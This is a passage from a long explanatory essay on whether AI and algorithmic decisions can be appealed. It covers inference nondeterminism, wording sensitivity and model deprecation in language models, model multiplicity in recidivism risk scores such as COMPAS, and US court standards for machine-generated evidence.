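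Both birthplaces are correct, so 80 versions of a biography are not a problem. A decision depends more on how often the conclusion changes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature 0 and varied only how many problems the server handled at once. For a Qwen model, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For a Llama model, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16.

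That is 2.5% and 1.2% of the answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, ranging from 93.7% to 94.0% for Qwen, because some answers became wrong while others became right. A bank that monitored only its average accuracy would see nothing unusual, even though some applicants' results would depend on the time of day.

School maths is a fairly easy test of repeatability, since a good model usually gives one answer a much higher probability than the rest. Hard legal questions are closer to the cases that people appeal. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked leading models of the time which side should win in 500 disputes based on real court cases. Even at temperature 0, the models sometimes switched sides when asked exactly the same question again.

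### What the fix costs

Thinking Machines Lab's fix makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

By 2026 the two best-known free programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, both offered such a mode. SGLang's builds on work by Thinking Machines Lab, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM's is still in beta, and users have to switch it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the chips that support the mode and a few dozen models on which the developers have confirmed it works, and says it may be slower.

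Deterministic modes can be a lot slower. On multi-chip servers, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, depending on the traffic. vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long, though the worst figures came from overloaded servers. A deterministic request can also slow down other users' requests. When Gond and colleagues added one deterministic request to ten ordinary ones, SGLang's output fell to about 415 tokens a second, compared with 931 when the extra request was also ordinary. They suggest that this is why companies mostly use determinism for debugging and verification rather than for serving customers.

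Both teams have faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed, then recalculate it in blocks of a fixed size and discard everything after the first mismatch. Only the requests that need determinism require this extra computation. Xin and colleagues noticed that many of the fast calculation routines already give consistent results, and that results vary because the server switches between routines as traffic changes. Their system fixes the choice of routines in advance, and it took only 1.01 to 1.22 times as long as the standard settings.

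Cost is therefore a weak excuse for failing to make a high-impact decision repeatable. Even at ten times the usual price, running a model on one loan application should cost very little compared with the loan.

Determinism could also allow an independent check of Ana's result, which the Houston teachers never had. If her lender used a model that anyone can download, an outside expert could load it, enter her application and compare the output with the lender's token by token. The expert would need the same type and number of chips, the same software and the same settings as the lender, since Xin and colleagues guarantee identical outputs only under those conditions. If the model considers each application separately, correcting Ana's file would not change anyone else's result.

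### Different words, different answer

A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same text, but it can give a different answer if the same facts are worded differently.

In medicine, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT added typing errors, extra spaces or more emotional language to patients' messages while keeping the clinical facts the same (*The Medium is the Message*, 2025). The changes made language models roughly 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to look after themselves instead of seeking care. In hiring, David Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose the better candidate from pairs of CVs, and they tended to favour whoever came first in the prompt. In law, Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) found that models' readings of legal texts depended heavily on how the question was phrased.

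All three studies tested models that have since been replaced by better ones, so the size of these effects today is uncertain. The medical result is the most troubling because people who write in a second language or in distress make more of these errors. They would therefore get worse advice more often, and a perfectly repeatable model would give it to them every time.

Setting the temperature to zero can hide the problem. In the example above, the model gave "approve" a probability of 27%. At temperature 0, Ana's lender would see "refuse" every time and might think the model was certain, whereas a few runs at temperature 1 would show that the case was close. A careful lender would look at the probabilities as well as the answer, and would also reword the application and reorder its sections to check whether anything besides the facts affects the decision.

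### When the model is gone before the appeal

Appeals take years, and hosted language models often don't last that long. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic retired the 19 February 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 19 February 2026. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, stopped working for customers on 15 June 2026, according to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. OpenAI plans to shut down the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027.

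The Houston ruling came almost three years after the teachers sued. In Austria, CK was still waiting for an explanation more than five years after her first court victory. If a hosted language model had rejected her, the provider would probably have retired that model and several of its successors by then.

A person can decide some appeals by reviewing the file afresh, but some objections can only be tested by running the old model. For example, an applicant who finds a wrong figure in their data wants to know whether the correct figure would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues count evidence that it would have among the few kinds strong enough to overturn a decision. Running the corrected file through a newer model doesn't establish what the old one would have done.

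Lenders can also lose track of which model they used. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the name "gpt-5.6" directs requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a lender needs to record the exact version, not just the name in its code. If a request doesn't set an effort level, Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, and Anthropic warns that the difference is visible only in cost, speed and results.

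Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it retires models because keeping them available is costly and complicated. It has committed to preserving their weights and hopes to make past models public again at some point. This commitment makes it possible in principle to rerun a decision later, but it doesn't entitle a refused applicant to a rerun. Reproducing the original answer exactly would also require the old software and chips.

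Outside experts face a further obstacle with Claude Fable 5.2, whose stored reasoning works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If an expert replays a lender's conversation from an unlinked account, Anthropic's system removes that reasoning before the model receives the text.

A lender can avoid most of this by downloading an open model and keeping a copy of everything it runs on. That seems reasonable to demand for decisions people can appeal. If the lender prefers a hosted model, its contract should cover access for as long as an appeal can last.

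### People are inconsistent too

People also judge the same case differently. In a 1974 study by Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge, 50 federal judges in the north-eastern United States proposed sentences for the same set of case files. In one extortion case, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company. Executives expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

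Those are disagreements between people, and a closer comparison is one person judging the same case twice. Sara Jackson and colleagues (2017) had pathologists examine the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. The pathologists repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% for atypia, a borderline abnormality. Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2012) found that fingerprint examiners changed about a tenth of their decisions when they looked at the same prints again after several months.

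The 1.2% to 2.5% of maths answers that changed with server traffic is small compared with these figures, but the comparison favours the models. Most of the maths problems were easy for them, while the pathologists had trouble with borderline cases. A fair test would give people and models the same borderline files twice, with small differences in wording.

Human inconsistency also does a different kind of damage from a flaw in a shared model. If one loan officer is unusually strict, Ana can try another bank and may well get a different answer. If many banks rent the same model and some phrase in her application makes a refusal more likely, they could all turn her down. Making the model deterministic would remove even the chance that one run happens to approve her.

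A model's consistency is much easier to test than a person's. Nobody can ask a judge to forget a case and decide it again, so researchers have to wait months or use invented files. A lender can run Ana's application through a model a hundred times in different wordings before replying to her, and pass it to a loan officer if the answers differ.

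## Reoffending scores: models that are equally accurate but disagree, and the case for simple ones

Even a model that always gives the same answer for the same case is only one of many its makers could have trained. If another would have been just as accurate but given someone the opposite answer, that person can reasonably ask why this one was used. Researchers have studied this problem closely in models that predict whether someone will commit another crime.

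Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to charges that included attempting to flee a traffic officer. Before sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system that rated him at high risk of reoffending. He got six years in prison and five years of supervision. As Katsikopoulos and Canellas recount in *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, Loomis could not examine the system's logic because its owner kept it secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal and said he would have received the same sentence anyway.

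COMPAS is not a deep network. Experts designed it by hand, and people could probably understand it if the company published it, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica released COMPAS scores and arrest records for thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, and argued that the scores were biased against black defendants, which the company disputed. Researchers have since trained many of their own models on the Broward data, and most of the findings below concern those models.

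### How equally accurate models can disagree

Model multiplicity is the existence of many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree on individual cases. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from the most accurate model of a given type, h₀, and define a set of near-best models:

S = { h : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε }

R is the share of people a model gets wrong, and ε is the extra error someone will tolerate, such as one percentage point.

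Suppose two models are each right about 90 of the same 100 people. With only two possible predictions, they disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The number of disagreements therefore ranges from zero, if both are wrong about the same ten people, to 20, if their errors have no overlap. In general, swapping h₀ for another model in the set can change at most a fraction 2R(h₀) + ε of the predictions.

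When there are more models to choose from, the choice can affect more people's predictions. Imagine ten models, each wrong about a different ten of the 100 people. Any two models disagree about only 20 people, but each of the 100 gets a different prediction from one model than from the other nine. Marx and colleagues therefore report two figures. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if h₀ were replaced with another near-best model. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one near-best model disagrees with h₀.

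On the Broward data, the best model misclassified 33% of people, so the formula would allow swapping models once to change as many as 66% of predictions. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the actual maximum was 17%, and ambiguity was 44%. Across eight datasets on rearrest and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the Broward data on violent crime, it was 73% for African-Americans and 37% for white people.

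These are worst cases, because the researchers' program searched for the models that disagreed most. When the researchers instead trained 1,100 variants of a standard regression, they found a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. A developer is therefore unlikely to pick such an extreme model by accident. But a search like this would make it easy to pick a model deliberately for the result it gives. The best model predicted that one person would be rearrested, and the program found another model with the same error rate that predicted the opposite.

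### What happens when a developer trains the model again

A model that is unstable under retraining may decide a person's case differently after an update. Companies call this "churn", according to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026). Churn happens because retraining changes the model's learned numbers, so it is separate from the rounding errors that make a single trained language model's output vary with server traffic.

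Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 random forests, which are collections of decision trees, on random resamples of the Broward data. They then calculated the chance that two of these models would agree about a given person:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are how many of them predict each outcome. Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. For about half the people in the test it was below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so their prediction was close to a coin toss.

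Singh and Castillo (2026) found much less disagreement in a study of prisons in Catalonia, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They used records of 17,542 releases to search for near-best scorecards. For the average person, two randomly chosen models from their 78 agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The models gave these similar answers even though their point scores were quite different.

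Part of the difference may arise because the Catalan models were not each trained on a different resample. Singh and Castillo suggest another cause, which is that their requirements rule out many models that would otherwise qualify as near-best. They required every model to treat adverse indicators as raising risk and progress in rehabilitation as lowering it, and they kept models whose error rates were similar across groups. If they are right, building some established knowledge into a model can also make its decisions less arbitrary.

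Deep networks have sources of variation that a points table lacks, including random starting weights, the order of the training records and often dropout, which switches off random units during training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained batches of 100 networks that differed only in these respects. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the networks averaged about 86% accuracy with very little spread. Yet at least two near-best networks disagreed on the labels of up to about half of the test images. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing pictures, the figure was typically below 20%. On tabular data, the random starting weights caused the most disagreement.

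The figure of one half makes the disagreement seem larger than it is, because an image counts if just one of as many as 100 networks gives a different answer. But Apicella and colleagues also found, using four explanation methods, that networks giving the same answer could rely on different inputs. A lender that retrained its network could therefore refuse the same applicant again but give different reasons in its letter, with each set of reasons accurate for its version of the model.

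Language models adapted to make decisions from tables have the same problem. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, turned each row of a table into sentences and trained 40 copies of the language model T0 on at most a few hundred examples, changing only the random seed. Models of similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions for 6% to 29% of cases, depending on the dataset. In a German credit dataset, the figure was 23% with 512 training examples, though any two models disagreed on only 7% of cases on average.

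T0 is an old model and these training sets were tiny, so a bank with a newer model and a million past loans might see less disagreement. In the experiment, though, more examples did not reliably reduce it. Going from 64 to 512 examples lowered disagreement from 19% to 8% on a dataset about cars but raised it from 18% to 23% on the credit data.

A model can also be confident in an unstable prediction. Hamman and colleagues made small changes to the model's internal representation of each case and measured how much its confidence moved. In data on hospital readmissions, 20% of predictions were confident but unstable by this test. A bank that sent only its low-confidence cases to a loan officer would miss predictions like these.

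### Averaging over models, and abstaining

One remedy is to train many models and average their predictions, which helps most when a clear majority agrees. If 51 of 101 models predict rearrest, another 101 could easily split the other way, so the person's result would still depend on chance.

In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) average the predictions of several models and refer a case to a person if the average is near the cut-off or if small changes to the input move the predictions too much. They tested this on a task in which language models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. About 40% of errors went unreviewed with one model, about 25% with an average of three, and about 15% with an average of 100. Most of the improvement was reached by ten models.

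The larger groups also sent more correct predictions to reviewers. When models all agree on a wrong prediction, neither averaging nor checking for disagreement will reveal the error.

Cooper and colleagues let the system abstain when self-consistency falls below a chosen threshold. In a well-known dataset on people's incomes, a typical single model was wrong 17% of the time. With a threshold of 0.75, the group of models was wrong on 8% of the cases it decided and would have been wrong on nearly 40% of those where it abstained. But at the same threshold, random forests would abstain on almost half the people in Broward County. Averaging before the vote reduces abstentions but leads to more errors in the cases the system decides.

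When the models disagree and the system gives no score, a judge still has to sentence the defendant, and these are the hardest cases to predict. Abstaining is more honest than reporting a score without disclosing the disagreement, provided that the judge knows what the missing score means and doesn't treat it as a sign of danger.

Averaging also makes a system harder to explain. Singh and Castillo propose instead to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any near-best model produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Each score then comes from one readable scorecard. Among people released in 2019, this policy wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not return to prison on a new sentence within five years, compared with 43% for a typical single scorecard. However, it missed 31% of those who did return, compared with 17%. Whether that trade is worthwhile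 depends on judgments about punishment and public safety, not on how many near-best models there are.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid complex models in the first place. Her first argument is that post-hoc explanations can't be completely faithful, because anything simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, a point Rao later made precise. If a simpler imitation agrees with the model for 90% of people, it gives a different answer for the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell which group they are in.

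A formula that matches a model's outputs can still be a wrong explanation of them. ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that race affected the scores. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can reproduce much of the behavior of a model that doesn't. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations. That would not make the scores fair, but it would make "because you are black" a false explanation of how COMPAS computed them.

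This argument works best against explanations that imitate a whole model, and less well against Shapley values, which come from the model's own scores.

Rudin also has practical objections to COMPAS. It uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistyped 1% of the entries, about 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one error. The score also doesn't depend on how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know the score leaves it out, which they could see from a published scorecard.

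Her best-known exhibit is a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from the Broward data. A reader applies the rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

1. A man aged 18 to 20: predict an arrest within two years.
2. Anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences: predict an arrest.
3. Anyone with more than three earlier offences: predict an arrest.
4. Everyone else: predict no arrest.

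According to Rudin, this list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions, both for people who are rearrested and for people who are not.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest total of

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm uses mathematical bounds to rule out most lists without checking them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

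Rudin attributes the accuracy of such a short list to multiplicity. If a great many models are nearly as good as the best one, there is a fair chance that at least one of them is simple. According to Apicella and colleagues, Semenova and colleagues later proved results of this kind and showed that noisier data tend to enlarge the set of near-best models. Reoffending data are very noisy because reoffending depends on jobs, friends, police patrols and luck, which criminal records don't contain. The disagreement between models that makes individual predictions look arbitrary is therefore also a reason to expect a simple model to be accurate enough.

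But choosing a simple model doesn't remove the arbitrariness. The 44% ambiguity in Broward County came entirely from linear scoring formulas, which are among the simplest models in use. The rule list also has an abrupt cutoff, predicting an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record but not once he turns 21. The list does let him see this and object to it, including to its use of his sex.

### How much accuracy simple models lose

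Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data, such as tables whose columns have a clear meaning. The evidence on reoffending supports her. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS predicted correctly for about 65% of people in Broward County, while a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did so for about 67%. Katsikopoulos and Canellas review further cases, including bail decisions, in which simple rules predicted people's behaviour at least as well as complex algorithms.

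In the more recent Catalan study, Singh and Castillo compared simple scorecards with CatBoost, a widely used kind of boosted trees that an outside audit had recommended to replace the prisons' existing formula. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions among people who returned to prison and the share among those who did not. CatBoost scored 70.7% and the scorecards 70.0%. The existing formula scored only 55.3% and missed 84% of the people who returned, so better data and labels mattered far more here than a more complex model.

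Boosted trees usually beat deep learning on tables when Rudin wrote, but that has since changed. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a new version of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It takes a whole table of past cases as input and predicts new ones without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, about the size of the Broward data, it beat carefully tuned boosted trees on average. In TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets from the same year, such networks also excelled on small tables, and other deep methods had caught up with boosted trees when given enough computing time.

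These results weaken any general claim that complex models gain nothing on tabular data, but they don't show a gain in predicting reoffending, where much of what determines the outcome is missing from the data. A developer who thinks a neural network would do better can test it and a scorecard on the same records and publish both results.

Images and text are different. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and argues that designers can build some interpretability into the networks. Her group's ProtoPNet, for example, identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. In the original 2019 tests, it was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks, though combining several ProtoPNets recovered some of the loss. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that changes to an image too small for people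 to notice could alter which parts the network treated as similar. A person can see which training photograph was matched without knowing why the network treated the two as similar.

The loss is clearest for text. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights were zero, so that people could trace small parts of the computation. Removing more connections made a model of a given size less capable, and larger models were hard to keep readable. Nobody has a short rule list that can read a psychologist's report. A prison could have a language model turn the report into a few columns for a simple scorecard, and staff could check those columns against the text. But the reasons for each entry would be as hard to verify as any other output of a language model.

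Some economists think that requiring simple models has drawbacks even for tabular data. Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) that a regulator does worse by allowing only fully transparent models if the best predictor is complex and the company's aims are not too far from the regulator's. They prefer to let the company use the complex model and focus the explanations on the particular harm the regulator fears. This is a good argument where a complex model does predict better. Even a small difference can matter, since the one-point tolerance that makes two models "equally accurate" amounts to 1,000 extra mistakes for every 100,000 people.

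Rudin makes two proposals. The stronger one would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would only require whoever introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems hard to object to, since it would show whether the added complexity improves accuracy and by how much. Rudin admits that good interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, so a careless comparison could make them look worse than they are.

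### Rearrest is not reoffending

All the Broward figures measure how well models predict arrests. Some people commit crimes without being caught, and police arrest others who have done nothing. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and that police arrest half of the offenders in the first but only a quarter in the second. The records will show 20 rearrests in the first and 10 in the second. A model that predicts these records perfectly will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. If police then use the scores to decide whom to watch, the next records will make the gap look even more justified.

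More accurate models can't correct this, because they learn to predict arrest rather than crime. Averaging a hundred models makes the prediction of arrest more stable, and the CORELS list makes it easier to understand. That clarity helps a little, because the list uses the word "arrest", while a judge could easily read a score labelled "risk of recidivism" as the risk of committing another crime.

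Catalonia uses a stricter definition, counting people as reoffending only if they are sentenced to prison again and serve the sentence. Singh and Castillo prefer this to rearrest because a court has tested the accusation, and because arrest rates often differ between groups. But it is harder to record, because some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence, which isn't reoffending. The researchers worked with justice department specialists to write a program that sorts these cases by the legal rules. The measure still misses undetected crimes and carries over any bias in who gets convicted.

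Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan go further in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), objecting to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then base decisions on the predictions. They examine eight such systems, including COMPAS, and find the same flaws in each. Developers measure something other than what people care about, social outcomes are hard to predict with any method, and people have little chance to contest the result. Wang and colleagues don't think redesign can easily fix these flaws, and they think developers should have to show that a system does no harm.

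They also argue that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A score estimates how likely Loomis was to be arrested again, but not whether six years in prison would reduce that likelihood more than three years or treatment would. Finding that out requires comparing what happens to similar people after different sentences, which a model trained only to predict rearrest doesn't do.

The case for reoffending scores needs evidence that they improve what happens in court. The usual defence is that judges predict reoffending with or without a score, and may do it worse without one. That is a fair point about any particular judge's intuition, but it doesn't show that scores improve outcomes. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, according to research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac that Katsikopoulos and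 Canellas describe. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

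## Machine evidence in court: tests of scientific validity

American rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing, which is one reason a Wisconsin judge could consult a risk score produced by a secret method when sentencing Eric Loomis. The rules do apply at trial, where a side that wants to present a technical conclusion to the jury may first have to convince the judge that the method behind it is sound. Trial courts therefore come closer than credit regulators or data protection authorities to asking for explainability, repeatability and grounding in theory together.

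### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert witnesses in US federal courts. The side calling an expert must show that, more likely than not:

1. the expert's knowledge will help the jury,
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data,
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods, and
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

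The "more likely than not" wording dates from 2023. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, says many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury instead of deciding them first.

Judges are rarely scientists, so the Supreme Court gave them guidance in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. It suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method behind the evidence, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Judges can weigh these factors flexibly. Some states, including Washington, still use the older test from *Frye* (1923), which is based mainly on general acceptance.

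Judges already apply these tests to experts who rely on AI. An article reprinted in the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describes *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, in which an expert used two software tools to value eight patents. He couldn't explain how the first calculated its scores, so the court excluded that part of his opinion. He could explain the second, which the vendor advertised as AI-powered, but he had given its input factors equal weight without any reason to think they tracked a patent's value. The court excluded that part too.

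In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a trust in New York, an expert had checked his damages figure with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot but couldn't remember his prompt or say what sources Copilot had used. The court put one investment question to Copilot on three of its own computers and got three different answers, between about $948,000 and $951,000. That spread of about 0.3% might be tolerable for some purposes, but nobody had shown the court how large the variation could get.

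### What the president's science advisers required

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a review of methods that compare traces from a crime, such as fingerprints, bullets and bite marks, with a possible source. The council said a method is valid only if studies have measured its repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy and shown that they are high enough for the intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner reaches the same result each time on the same samples, and reproducible if different examiners reach the same result on them. To be accurate, it must let examiners recognise samples that share a source and tell apart samples that don't.

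The council added a second stage, which requires that the examiner applied the method properly and does not overstate the result, even if the method is valid in general. These requirements closely follow the last two conditions of Rule 702.

Bite-mark comparison failed the council's test. Fingerprint comparison passed, but with more errors than jurors might expect. In a study by the FBI and outside researchers, examiners declared 6 false matches in 3,628 comparisons of prints from different people, or about 1 in 600. The council wanted courts to hear a more cautious figure of 1 in 306, the highest error rate plausibly consistent with the study's result.

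The report is not binding, and the Justice Department declined to adopt its recommendations on what courts should admit. Its approach still suits deep learning unusually well. Fingerprint examiners who compare two prints by eye can't fully describe how they reach a judgment, so the council treated the examiner as a black box and asked for studies in which many examiners work on problems whose answers the researchers already know. Researchers can test a neural network in the same way.

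### What a clean test proves

Suppose a company tests a face comparison network on 300 pairs of photographs, each showing two different people, and it never declares a match. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

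(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A system that wrongly matches one pair in a hundred would therefore pass this test without an error about one time in twenty. Statisticians approximate the upper limit on the error rate by dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 error-free trials. A single false match among the 300 trials would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

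Software is easier to test than human examiners because a computer can run millions of comparisons, while collecting even a few thousand from examiners is difficult. But the trials must be independent. A deterministic network given the same pair 300 times returns the same answer each time, so those runs count as one trial. The upper limit on the error rate also applies only to the mix of people in the test. If only 30 of the 300 pairs show people from the defendant's ethnic group, and the network makes no errors on those 30, its error rate for that group could still be as high as 9.5%.

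An error rate also applies only to the version of a network that was tested. Networks with the same average accuracy can disagree about individual cases, so a vendor that retrains its product needs to test it again before an expert can cite an error rate for it in court.

### A video with added detail

The best-known American ruling on AI-enhanced video went against the defence. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, had charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting outside a bar in 2021. A bystander filmed part of the shooting on a phone. Puloka claimed self-defence, and his lawyers wanted to show the jury a sharper version of the video that a video editor had made with a commercial program from Topaz Labs.

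Programs of this kind use networks trained on many pairs of blurred and sharp images. The network fills in a blurred patch with detail that usually accompanies such patches in its training data. The result can look very convincing even if that detail wasn't really there. In this case, the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. The prosecution's forensic video analyst testified that the program had added and altered shapes. The editor had no forensic training and didn't know which videos the developer had used to train the program.

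In *State v. Puloka* (March 2024), Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced film, though the jury could still watch the original. The technique failed the *Frye* test because forensic video analysts had not accepted it. He also thought the film would confuse the jury, because the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown".

In *Puloka*, which people sometimes cite as a ruling against black boxes, the defence also had no test results to show how well its program performed. It could have filmed staged scenes with a good camera, degraded the films to phone quality, enhanced them and counted how often the program moved a hand or added an object that wasn't there. If someone had published such tests and analysts had come to trust them, the program's opacity might have mattered less. The ruling also came from a single trial judge and doesn't bind other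 courts.

### Face recognition in tests and in casework

A face recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers and is trained to give photographs of the same person similar lists. To search for a suspect, the program compares the list for the police image with the list for every photograph in a database, called a gallery, and returns the photographs with the most similar lists.

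NIST, the US standards institute, has repeatedly tested the accuracy of face-recognition programs. In 2014 the best program failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches. By 2018 the figure was 0.2%, in a gallery of 26.6 million photographs. In later rounds, the best programs came close to 0.1% with good-quality portraits in a gallery of 12 million people. NIST attributes most of the remaining failures to ageing, injuries and poor images.

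These figures count only searches for people who are in the gallery, and they count a search as a success if the right person comes first. Police often have the program list the closest faces however weak the resemblance, so when the culprit isn't in the gallery, every name on the list is wrong. Setting a minimum score for a match reduces this problem but makes the program miss more people who are in the gallery.

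The size of the gallery matters as well. In a simplified example, a program that wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons would still produce about ten false matches in a search of ten million photographs.

Error rates can also differ between demographic groups. In 2019 NIST found that many face recognition programs comparing two photographs falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The differences varied widely between programs and were small for some of the most accurate, so a court needs the figures for the program the police used.

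Casework also starts with worse pictures. A frame from a shop camera may show a face from above, in shadow and under a hood, and an analyst may crop or brighten the image before the search. A person then chooses one candidate from the software's list, and a test of the software alone doesn't measure that step.

Francisco Arteaga's case in New Jersey went through most of these steps. After an armed robbery at a shop in 2019, state analysts searched for a match to a face from the security footage and found none. Local detectives sent the footage to the New York City police, where an analyst chose a different still, ran a search and offered Arteaga as a "possible match". Two witnesses then picked Arteaga's photograph from sets that police showed them.

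The witnesses' choices are much weaker evidence than independent confirmation of the search would be, because a face search finds people who look like the culprit. If it returns an innocent man, he is likely to resemble the culprit more than the other people in the set do, so an honest witness may well pick him.

Prosecutors did not plan to tell the jury about the search, so the tests for expert evidence would never have applied to it. Arteaga's lawyers asked for details of the search, but the trial judge refused their request. An appeals court reversed that decision in *State v. Arteaga* (June 2023). It held that the defence needed information such as the program's identity and error rates, any changes to the photograph, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications, because the reliability of the search was relevant to whether police had the right man.

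Arteaga won the means to test the search, but the court did not rule on whether face recognition is reliable. The reasoning resembles that of the Houston ruling on teachers who couldn't recompute their scores. This kind of disclosure may be more useful to a defendant than an account of the network's layers, because if the analyst's list contained 200 other people, a jury can understand that without an expert.

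### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers expert testimony. It is less clear what happens when a machine's conclusion reaches the jury without an expert, for example through an officer who only ran a face recognition program. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

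The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The version it published for comment in August 2025, quoted in Zierman's *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), applied to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Such evidence had to meet Rule 702's four conditions if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the rule exempted simple instruments such as thermometers, and the committee had voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department against.

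More than 70 written comments followed, and the commenters disagreed about whether the problem exists. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

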